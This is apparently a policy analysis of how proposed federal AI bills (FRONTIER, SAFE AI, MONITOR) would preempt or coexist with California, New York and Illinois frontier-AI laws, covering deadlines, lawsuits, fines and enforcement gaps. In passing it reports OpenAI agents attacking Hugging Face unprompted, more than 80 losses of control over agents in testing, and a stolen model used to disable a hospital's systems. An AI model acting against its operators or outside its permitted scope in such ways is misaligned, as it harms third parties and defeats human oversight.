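The simpler way is to add federal duties and leave every state duty in force. Developers would have to obey both, and nobody would need to decide which was stronger. A weaker state duty would add little work for developers, since a company that meets the stronger duty has usually met the weaker one.

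The other way is to override state rules in general but keep those that are stronger than the federal ones. Federal medical privacy rules work roughly like this. A state privacy provision that conflicts with them stays in force only if it is "more stringent", so someone has to compare the state and federal provisions.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe its floor in slightly different terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling, empowering states to adopt stronger protections". Maloy, a Utah Republican, says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Jacobs's description would fit either a floor that allows only stronger state safeguards or one that also allows safeguards that differ from the federal ones without being stronger. Maloy's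 fits the broader kind better, because she doesn't say that a state's own safeguards must be stronger. A court would go by the statute's wording, so the sponsors need to specify in the bill which kind they intend.

### What each proposal would require

Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision drops the July bill's ceiling on state transparency, audit and incident rules but still relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit developers.

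Of the three proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. States could therefore add many of their own. New York, for example, could revive its abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, a limit the federal act lacks. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

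Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers choose both the tests and the standards.

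The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI control the pace of AI development, which no state law attempts. CAISI could make companies specify and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without meaningful human involvement.

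The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for fines. The new liability would apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since nobody at OpenAI told them to do it. It might not help the patient in the stolen-weights example, because the model that disabled the hospital's computers did what the thieves wanted, and a court might not call that unintended. She might still have to sue for negligence under state law.

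The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, they would take effect on September 1, 2028, eight months after Illinois's audit requirement does. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Some delay is hard to avoid, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. But that doesn't justify waiting 18 months for incident reports, which California already accepts through an online portal.

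Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a federal license before releasing an advanced model. Like Trahan's bill, it relies on IVOs to evaluate models. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law requiring it.

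Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That is true of the government's actions in June, when it imposed a license requirement on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It is less true of the White House's September accord, which companies joined voluntarily.

| Law or proposal | Who evaluates models | What safety standard applies | Is approval needed before release? | Can the government stop a model? |
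|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, which must describe how it uses outside evaluators | The developer's own framework | No | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | No binding federal standard | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Standards set by the government | No general license, but the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately |
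| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The conditions for federal approval | Yes | Yes |

### Which deadline would apply to the stolen weights

Suppose one of these bills is in force on March 1, 2027, when the hypothetical developer learns that thieves have stolen its model's weights and used the model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would fall on March 4. The federal deadline proposed in June was 15 days, and the one proposed in July was 72 hours. A future proposal could be stricter. The table shows what would happen under each kind of floor. It leaves out the separate 24-hour warning that New York requires when an incident poses an imminent danger.

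| Federal deadline | Federal report due | New York report due if all state duties stay | New York report due if only stronger state duties stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | March 16 | March 4 | March 4 |
| 72 hours | March 4 | March 4 | Unclear, because the deadlines are the same |
| 24 hours | March 2 | March 4 | Possibly none |

A longer federal deadline would give the developer no extra time in New York. The developer would have to report to the state by March 4 and could wait until March 16 to report to the federal government, although it would probably send both reports together.

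A shorter federal deadline could cause more trouble. If the act spared only stronger state duties, a 24-hour federal rule might override New York's 72-hour rule and end the developer's duty to report to the state. The federal government would learn of the attack sooner, but state officials might not learn of it at all. Congress could prevent this by preserving all state reporting duties or by requiring the federal agency to forward reports to the states.

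If the federal rule also covered thefts that hurt nobody, as the July bill's did, it would add a duty that the states lack without weakening state law.

### Deciding which law is stronger

Whole reporting rules are harder to compare than deadlines, which are numbers. The June draft's incident rule, for example, was looser than New York's on the deadline and on deceptive models, but stricter on thefts that injured nobody. If Congress combined that rule with a floor that left only stronger state rules in force, whether New York's rule survived would depend on exactly what a court compared.

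The federal and state laws could each be judged as a whole. The Clean Air Act takes this approach to California's car emission standards, which must be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so California can be looser on one pollutant if it is stricter on others. This method would be risky for states that regulate frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act is plainly stronger overall than New York's RAISE Act, so New York could lose its entire law, including the parts that are stricter than the federal ones. The more Congress demanded of developers, the harder it would be for a state law to survive, even if some of its provisions were stricter.

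A duty-by-duty comparison would compare federal and state rules on incident reporting separately from those on audits. Illinois could keep a demanding audit rule even if its incident rule were preempted. But this still wouldn't settle which incident rule is stronger, since each is stricter on some points.

The most detailed comparison would weigh state and federal law one provision at a time. New York would keep its 72-hour deadline and its rule on deceptive models, while the federal rule would cover thefts that injured nobody. States would lose the least under this approach, but developers would have to follow a combination of rules that no legislature had voted on.

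Even on a single point, it can be unclear whether a state law is stronger than a federal one. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted version of each audit report. Suppose a federal law gave government evaluators complete access to a company's models but kept their findings secret. The regulator would learn more under the federal law, but the public would learn more under the Illinois one. Neither law would be stronger in every respect, so a court would have to guess which kind of oversight Congress cared about more.

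Courts would make these decisions by default, but a developer might wait years for a final ruling. Congress could instead assign them to an agency, as it did in a 1999 financial privacy law that lets federal regulators determine whether a state's protections are greater. Under the three AI bills, the obvious choice would be the new regulator in the Commerce Department. States would have reason to worry, because President Trump ordered the same department in December 2025 to identify state AI laws it considers too onerous. A third option is to let the states decide, as SB 53 does by allowing California's emergency office to accept a federal reporting standard as equivalent.

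CSIS notes that disagreements over definitions have often been significant obstacles to passing legislation. Congress could avoid most of the disagreement here by leaving every state duty on frontier AI in place unless a company could not obey both the state and federal laws.

### State limits on a model with federal approval

Even a well-written federal floor might not protect every stronger state law, because a court could find that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. This risk is greatest under the MONITOR Act. Suppose the federal regulator approved a model and New York then banned its release as too dangerous. The ban would be stronger than the federal rule in the ordinary sense, but the developer could argue that Congress wanted the federal decision to be final.

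Courts have faced similar disputes over prescription drugs, which also need federal approval. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker under state law over an inadequate warning, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. But in 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an opioid painkiller the agency had approved. These cases suggest states could probably ask more of the developer of an approved model, for example by requiring it to publish more about the risks, but might not be able to keep the model off the market. If Schiff wants states to have that power, his bill should grant it explicitly.

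The revised FRONTIER Act poses less of a problem here. It doesn't require federal approval, so a state ban would be unlikely to contradict a federal decision to approve.

### The case for a single national standard

The main argument against floors is that companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. A large developer would answer to the federal regulator, to California, New York and Illinois, and to any state that acted later. Many in the industry want preemption for this reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Trump administration officials want it to encourage innovation.

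A floor would also give up the uniformity that Obernolte has long sought. According to LawAI, he tried for months to find a Democrat who would back an AI bill with preemption before Trahan agreed. Some Democrats share his goal. Representative Scott Peters of California said in a press release from Obernolte that he supported the July bill because it offered "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

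Uniformity matters more for state laws that restrict the model itself than for those that require paperwork. A developer could send New York an extra report without changing anything elsewhere. If New York banned a model, the developer would have to block users there or change the product for the whole country. And if a state copied the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth but set them lower, a developer with staff in that state might have to slow its research everywhere or move. One state's legislature would then be making a decision that greatly affects national security and people who can't vote in its elections.

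This argument is serious, but it concerns laws that no state has enacted. A company can usually comply with the existing state laws by following the strictest version of each duty. A federal floor would also keep the clauses that let developers meet some state duties by following an approved federal standard. Congress could make those clauses easier to use by matching the states' definitions except where it has a reason to differ.

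Federal floors also protect the public if the federal system starts late or turns out to be weak. During the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents under state law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organizations ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, which the SAFE AI Act would provide but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.

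The case for a floor is therefore strongest for the revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves the most for states to do. It is weaker for the MONITOR Act, at least once the federal regulator has shown that it can evaluate models competently. By then Congress would have some evidence, which it lacks today, about whether state limits on approved models were still useful.

Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in June. Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties.

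Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a federal floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. President Trump, who wants a national standard that overrides state laws, could still veto the bill, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

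## Executive orders and lawsuits against the state frontier laws

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to sue over state AI laws, withhold money from states that have them, and look for federal rules that might override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court blocks them. By early December 2026, no agency was publicly known to have used the order against either one. Companies' free speech lawsuits against other California disclosure laws are the more immediate threat, and one of them led to a ruling in November 2026 that is awkward for SB 53.

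### The five tools in the December 2025 order

Only the Justice Department met its deadline under the order, according to Andy Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary published on June 22, 2026.

| Tool | What the order asks for | Progress | Used against SB 53 or RAISE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Lawsuits against state AI laws | Began on January 9, 2026; joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April | No reported suit |
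| Commerce Department list | A public evaluation naming "onerous" state laws, due in March 2026 | Missing as of June 22, with no sign of it since | No |
| Conditions on federal money | Less broadband money for states on the list, and possible conditions on other grants | No broadband notice as of June 22 | No |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | A proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | Not due until 90 days after the Commerce list | No |
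| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement on when federal law preempts state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | Missed its March deadline; has proposed a statement | No |

The task force's one success is weak evidence that it would succeed against California. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the same day that the Justice Department joined the case, before the court blocked the act. California would surely resist more. Jung also points out that the department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would face greater challenges in cases it brought itself. One likely difficulty is that a free speech claim belongs to the company that has to speak, not to the federal government. The department might struggle to find a company willing to sue over the frontier laws, since OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's final version.

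SB 53 and RAISE are obvious candidates for the Commerce Department's list, because the White House asked the department to include laws that may unconstitutionally compel disclosure. In February, Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked the department to list RAISE along with Colorado's act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. In their letter, which Evans's office published, they argued that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

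Putting either law on the list would put some of its state's broadband money at risk and could lead to a lawsuit, but the law would remain just as binding. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes the Commerce Department identifying laws and then referring them to the task force, but the Colorado case shows that the task force can act without waiting for a referral.

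The order's funding conditions could put real pressure on states. Agencies must consider whether they can require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws while it receives a discretionary grant. California might then have to suspend SB 53 for several years to get money for something unrelated. But a state can turn down a grant and keep its law. It could also challenge the condition in court, because the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal money to be clear and related to the program's purpose. The order ties broadband funding to AI laws on the grounds that conflicting state laws threaten the growth of AI applications that need fast networks, but the connection between rural broadband and a report on bioweapons risk is weak.

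An FCC disclosure standard would be the most direct replacement for SB 53, but the FCC probably lacks the power to impose one. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, not over the safety of AI models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned an earlier FCC attempt to preempt state laws. Those laws restricted city-owned broadband networks, a subject much closer to the FCC's usual work.

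The FTC's tool hardly applies to the frontier laws, because neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires developers to change a model's outputs, and both prohibit them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The order does not seem to have deterred many legislatures. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

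### Does publishing a safety framework count as compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
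- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **The lenient test**, known as *Zauderer* after a 1985 case, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws survive it.

The closest case about AI concerns AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. xAI sued in December 2025, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use (quoted in Reason, 2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. He thought it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary.

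xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard arguments on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency duties in all three state frontier laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. xAI also argues that AB 2013 is vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. Those arguments are less of a danger to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

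A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief defending AB 2013, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Months later, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about climate disclosures, and that decision should make California less confident about SB 53.

On November 9, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One would make companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The other, in a law called SB 261, would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish reports on their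 financial risks from climate change.

SB 261 looks similar to SB 53. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* pointed out before the ruling that SB 261 requires a company to publicly describe a risk and what it is doing about it. At that hearing, one judge asked how a company could discuss its risk management without making evaluative judgments, according to JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. A frontier AI framework requires similar judgments. A developer has to use California's definition of catastrophic risk to explain how it decides whether a model is capable of contributing to a catastrophe, even if it considers the idea speculative.

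Companies could also cite an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on children's online safety. That law required businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses "opine on" the risks. Businesses would have submitted the reports to the state in confidence, so confidentiality might not protect SB 53's summaries on internal use either.

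California's best answer is that SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices but doesn't dictate their conclusions. A developer may write that it considers the risk of a catastrophe tiny and takes few precautions. By contrast, the cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate that courts have struck down required sellers to repeat one side of a scientific dispute. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies. Leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to.

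The state could add that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product, while SB 261 required companies across the economy to discuss how climate change might affect their finances. Preventing mass deaths is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have.

The commercial speech argument is weaker for disclosures about catastrophic risk than for disclosures about training data. Customers may want to know whether a model is likely to escape their control, but most potential victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer. If a court therefore decided that a framework wasn't commercial speech, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. A company could then argue that the state should collect frameworks privately instead of making developers publish them.

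These rulings cast real doubt on SB 53's requirement to publish a framework, but the law's more factual duties look fairly safe. However, the climate ruling is preliminary, and a court might accept that describing a safety policy differs from giving an opinion on climate risk.

### Does California regulate conduct in other states?

Under the constitutional doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not unduly burden trade with other states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. FEE, a free-market group, considers SB 53 and RAISE "particularly open to challenge" because they regulate AI labs before deployment and offer only diffuse protection to each state's own residents.

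If a developer trained a model in Texas and used it only there, California would still want a summary of any assessment the developer made of catastrophic risks from that use. The developer could fairly ask why this concerns California, and the state could reply that a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not stop at the Texas border.

The Supreme Court made such challenges much harder in 2023. It rejected one against a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that recent state AI proposals have constitutional flaws but concedes that a recent ruling narrowed the doctrine.

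SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law because many of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California, so the state is largely regulating its own companies. The law also sets no rules for how to build a model. A court could still strike it down if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, but the paperwork costs large developers very little.

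New York's position is slightly weaker because fewer of the developers are based there and because its registration rule restricts trade more directly than a duty to publish does. But RAISE treats New York and out-of-state companies alike, and registration requires only information and a fee. This challenge would probably fail against both laws.

### Could federal testing or licensing conflict with state duties?

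A developer can currently obey federal law and both state laws at the same time. A developer that gives the government early access to a model under the voluntary June 2026 order can still publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If the government's tests produced classified results, the developer could redact them, since both state laws allow redactions for national security.

A binding federal order could conflict with a state reporting duty. Suppose the Commerce Department gave the hypothetical developer an export license on the condition that it tell nobody about the stolen weights during a federal investigation. If the theft had injured someone, New York would still require a report within 72 hours. The condition, if lawful, would probably override the state duty, but only for that incident. A request from federal investigators would not override it.

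The federal government's most useful precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, even though no act of Congress expressly preempted it. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with national security policy on AI.

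But in *Garamendi* the president had made agreements with foreign governments to settle the same claims differently. No comparable agreement covers frontier AI safety disclosures. The December 2025 order's preference for "minimally burdensome" regulation is not a federal law that a company could violate by complying with California's law.

### Which state duties are most exposed

If Congress does nothing, both SB 53 and RAISE will probably survive in some form. A lawsuit would be more likely to remove particular duties than a whole act. These are rough estimates of how each duty would fare in the Ninth Circuit:

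| Duty | Most relevant case | Risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | SB 261's climate-risk reports, which the court blocked | High, perhaps close to even odds |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The same | High |
| Send the state confidential summaries on internal use | The reports on risks to children, which the court blocked | Moderate |
| Publish basic facts about a model | AB 2013, still in force while xAI appeals | Low, unless xAI wins broadly |
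| Report critical safety incidents | Companies' reports of their own emissions, which the court allowed | Low |

RAISE has somewhat better odds than SB 53 of surviving a compelled-speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal judges in New York, and the appeals court there used the lenient test in 2009 to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. But RAISE requires developers to describe their safeguards "in detail", and any further reporting rules from the state's new AI office would give companies more to challenge.

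The framework requirement is the most vulnerable to a lawsuit, and losing it would matter most. The risk summaries and the rule that developers must follow their own commitments both depend on it. Without it, California would mostly be left with basic product facts and reports of incidents that had already hurt someone. A court could also block the requirement for a long time before any final judgment. The Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 in November 2025 with a short, unexplained order, and California still cannot enforce the law.

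## Timing and enforcement when federal rules replace state ones

If Congress enacted the July FRONTIER Act unchanged on July 1, 2027, most state duties on frontier developers could end that day. Most of the federal duties would start six months to a year later, and one has no fixed start date. The maximum fine for a month-long violation would be far higher than under state law, but state attorneys general might be unable to seek it until the Commerce Department wrote rules that the bill doesn't require.

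### The first year under the July FRONTIER Act

The preemption clause in the House of Representatives' text has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days, until December 28, 2027, to issue the main regulations and open a system for incident reports. Large developers would not need a framework, an auditor or a registration until July 1, 2028.

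The table assumes that the ban on "new" state obligations covers existing state laws, as the sponsors seem to intend. If courts applied the ban only to later laws, most state duties would continue, leaving little or no gap.

| Duty | When the federal version would start | Gap after state duties end |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | July 1, 2027 | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | By December 28, 2027 | Up to 6 months |
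| Send summaries on internal use | About March 28, 2028, three months after the reporting system is due | About 9 months |
| Publish and follow a framework | July 1, 2028 | 12 months |
| Register with the government | July 1, 2028 | 12 months in New York and Illinois |
| Hire a compliance auditor | July 1, 2028 | 6 months, since Illinois's duty would have begun on January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a license | No state has this duty |

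A developer could take down its safety framework on July 1, 2027 and not publish another for a year. That would also weaken its transparency reports, because the bill requires them to cover risk assessments made under "the frontier AI framework at issue". A developer without a framework could say it had nothing to report.

Suppose the developer learns of the stolen weights and the hospital attack on September 1, 2027. New York would have required a report by September 4. The federal deadline is also 72 hours, but developers must report through a system that might not exist until late December. The bill doesn't specify whether developers would have to report older incidents once the system opened.

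The developer would still have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, and general American law and the EU's rules would still apply. But no American law would require the developer to maintain a safety framework or tell a regulator about risks from internal use.

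The duty to hire an IVO could start much later than the rest. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on December 28, 2027, the largest developers would have until December 28, 2028 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until mid-2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin. ARI objects that this private audit market "will take years to set up" while preemption would be immediate. ARI is probably right about the market, but the states don't require anything comparable to an IVO assessment. Losing the framework and incident duties, which California already enforces, would be more serious.

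### Keeping state duties until federal ones start

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But it wanted Congress to ensure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready", according to *What They’re Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill compiled by Lori Trahan's office.

Congress could keep state rules in force until the corresponding federal ones apply by adding a sentence such as "A state requirement remains enforceable against a developer until that developer must comply with the corresponding requirement of this Act." California's incident rule would then last until the federal reporting system opened, and its framework rule until July 1, 2028. A company that met California's revenue threshold but spent too little on AI to need a federal framework would stay under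 California's framework rule indefinitely. The sponsors might not want that result, but it follows from one-to-one preemption.

A simpler option is to delay the whole preemption clause for a year. This would work for frameworks, because the bill sets their start date, but not for incident reports if the reporting system opened late. Congress could also let the Under Secretary certify when each federal duty was ready, although an official who wanted to end state regulation might certify too early.

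Tying preemption to the start of federal duties would also change developers' incentives. Under the July text, developers have less work to do if the Commerce Department is slow. If state duties continued until the federal ones began, companies that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to push the department to finish on time. The burden on them would be small, since they would only have to keep doing what state law already required.

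A second gap concerns violations that happened before the federal law passed. The July bill bars states from trying to "enforce" the laws it overrides, with no exception for earlier conduct. If a developer broke SB 53 in May 2027 and California had not won its case by July, the developer could ask the court to dismiss the case. California could argue that Congress didn't mean to forgive past violations, but a sentence in the bill preserving those cases would remove the doubt.

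### The office that would write the rules

Another objection is that the July bill barely creates the office the federal system depends on. The bill defines the Under Secretary in one line, only as an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill authorizes no budget for the office and no special salaries for technical experts, and it lets the Under Secretary charge developers only enough to cover the cost of registration.

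Within 180 days, this office would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework count as significant. It would also have to build two confidential reporting systems. Federal agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations and consider public comments before finalizing them, so six months would be tight even for an established office.

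The June draft gave most of this work to CAISI and authorized a much larger budget for it. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overhead, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for 60 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contractors. CAISI's staff also specialize in testing models, which is different work from writing regulations and supervising auditors. The Under Secretary could borrow some of them, but then CAISI would have fewer people to test models.

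The Commerce Department has a poor record on AI deadlines. It never finished its 2024 reporting rule for frontier developers, and it missed the March 2026 deadline for its list of onerous state AI laws. Politics may explain these failures better than staffing does, but politics could also delay the new regulations.

The sponsors could fix much of this by adding a budget, hiring powers and a role for CAISI. Even without those changes, the duty to publish a framework would begin on July 1, 2028, whether or not the Under Secretary had set minimum requirements. Incident reporting could be delayed more easily because it depends on a working system.

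### A three-year limit or a permanent ban

If Congress enacted the June draft on July 1, 2027, its three-year ban would end on July 1, 2030, while the July bill's ban would be permanent.

In the fourth year, California could probably enforce SB 53 again without a new vote. The Supreme Court treated state insolvency laws as suspended rather than repealed while a federal bankruptcy act was in force, so they took effect again when Congress repealed the act in 1878. The June draft forbids states to let their laws "continue in effect", which makes the same outcome a little less certain for SB 53, so a cautious legislature would pass its law again.

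States could also go further than they had before. By then, they would have about two years of experience with the June draft's audits. A legislature could see whether federal officials had investigated incidents and whether developers had fixed the problems auditors found. Adding the same three-year limit to the July bill would give states much less evidence, because the first IVO reports might not appear until a year before preemption expired. It would make more sense to start the three years when the federal duties took effect.

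A time limit on preemption does not guarantee that states get their powers back. In 1998 Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. AI developers would have a strong incentive to seek the same treatment, especially if they had built their compliance programs around the federal rules.

States might also be poorly prepared to use their powers in year four. New York funds its new AI office partly by charging large developers, and would probably lose that money if federal law ended the state's registration rule. The office made its first full-time hire only in 2026. California's emergency office would have no incident reports of its own from the previous three years, and staff who had learned to read such reports might have left. Rebuilding could easily take a year or two.

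This problem would be worse under permanent preemption, because a state would have little reason to keep experts whose work it could never use. If a later president then cut the federal program, no state could quickly take over. Congress could reduce the risk under either version by sending federal incident reports to state emergency agencies as well as attorneys general.

### Who can sue, and for how much

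Under the three state laws, only the state's attorney general can sue for the main fines. The July bill would let the U.S. attorney general sue, along with any state attorney general who opted in to receive federal reports. A state without a frontier law could therefore help enforce the federal one. Attorneys general could also ask a court to order compliance.

The weakness is that states opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. Without those regulations, a company could argue that no state had validly opted in and that only the federal government could sue.

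Federal officials could also take over a state's case. A state would normally have to notify them before suing, and the U.S. attorney general could intervene. If the federal government had already sued over a violation, states could not sue the same developer over it while that case was pending. If the state had sued first, the court would have to pause the state's case on the overlapping violations once the federal government sued. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement approved by a court might end the state's case permanently.

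The table compares the maximum fines for a first violation that lasts 30 days. It counts each continuing violation once under state law and assumes that Illinois's framework duty has begun.

| Violation lasting 30 days | California, New York and Illinois combined | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Late incident report | $3 million | $30 million |
| No published framework | $3 million | $30 million, but nothing for developers below the spending threshold |
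| No current registration | $60,000 (New York and Illinois only) | $300,000 |
| Disobeying an emergency order | No equivalent | $300 million |

For the hypothetical developer with $800 million in yearly revenue, a $30 million fine would be 3.75% of revenue, and a $3 million fine would be less than 0.4%. The maximum fine for a late report would be the same under the June draft and the July bill.

The state figures could be too low because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the state laws have no daily cap. If courts in all three states treated each day of a late report as a separate violation, the total could reach at least $90 million. But the laws don't require courts to count that way, and a judge might well refuse.

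A large maximum fine also does little if nobody seeks it. Suppose all three states would certainly sue over a late report and win the full $3 million. A $30 million federal fine with a 10% chance of being imposed would have the same expected cost. The federal system would therefore deter violations better than the states do unless federal officials almost never sued, and a working opt-in for state attorneys general would make such weak enforcement much less likely.

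### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 16, 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack shows what a state could still do under general law. It rests on two statutes: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the community.

California accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and of misleading the public about its precautions. The California Attorney General's Office says the Hugging Face hack was not an isolated failure and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over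 a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay improperly obtained money, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if it counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated by counting deceptive marketing communications about pelvic mesh.

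The July bill's reporting rule doesn't require an injury, while SB 53's generally does. If the bill's rule had been in force and all 80 incidents had involved frontier models, reporting each one 30 days late could have brought fines totaling up to $2.4 billion. Under SB 53, most of the incidents would probably have brought no fine. California might also have learned of the incidents by opting in to the federal reports, without having to fight OpenAI over subpoenas.

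How much of the suit would survive preemption depends on the claim and on what the state asks the court to order. These are rough judgments:

| Part of the case | 2025 House moratorium | June 2026 draft | July FRONTIER Act | Bills that keep stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that OpenAI misled the public | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Claim that its testing was unfair or a public nuisance | In doubt | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives |
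| Order to isolate or monitor tests better | In doubt | In doubt | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Order to publish risk assessments, hire an auditor or report incidents to the state | In doubt | In doubt | Probably barred | Probably survives |
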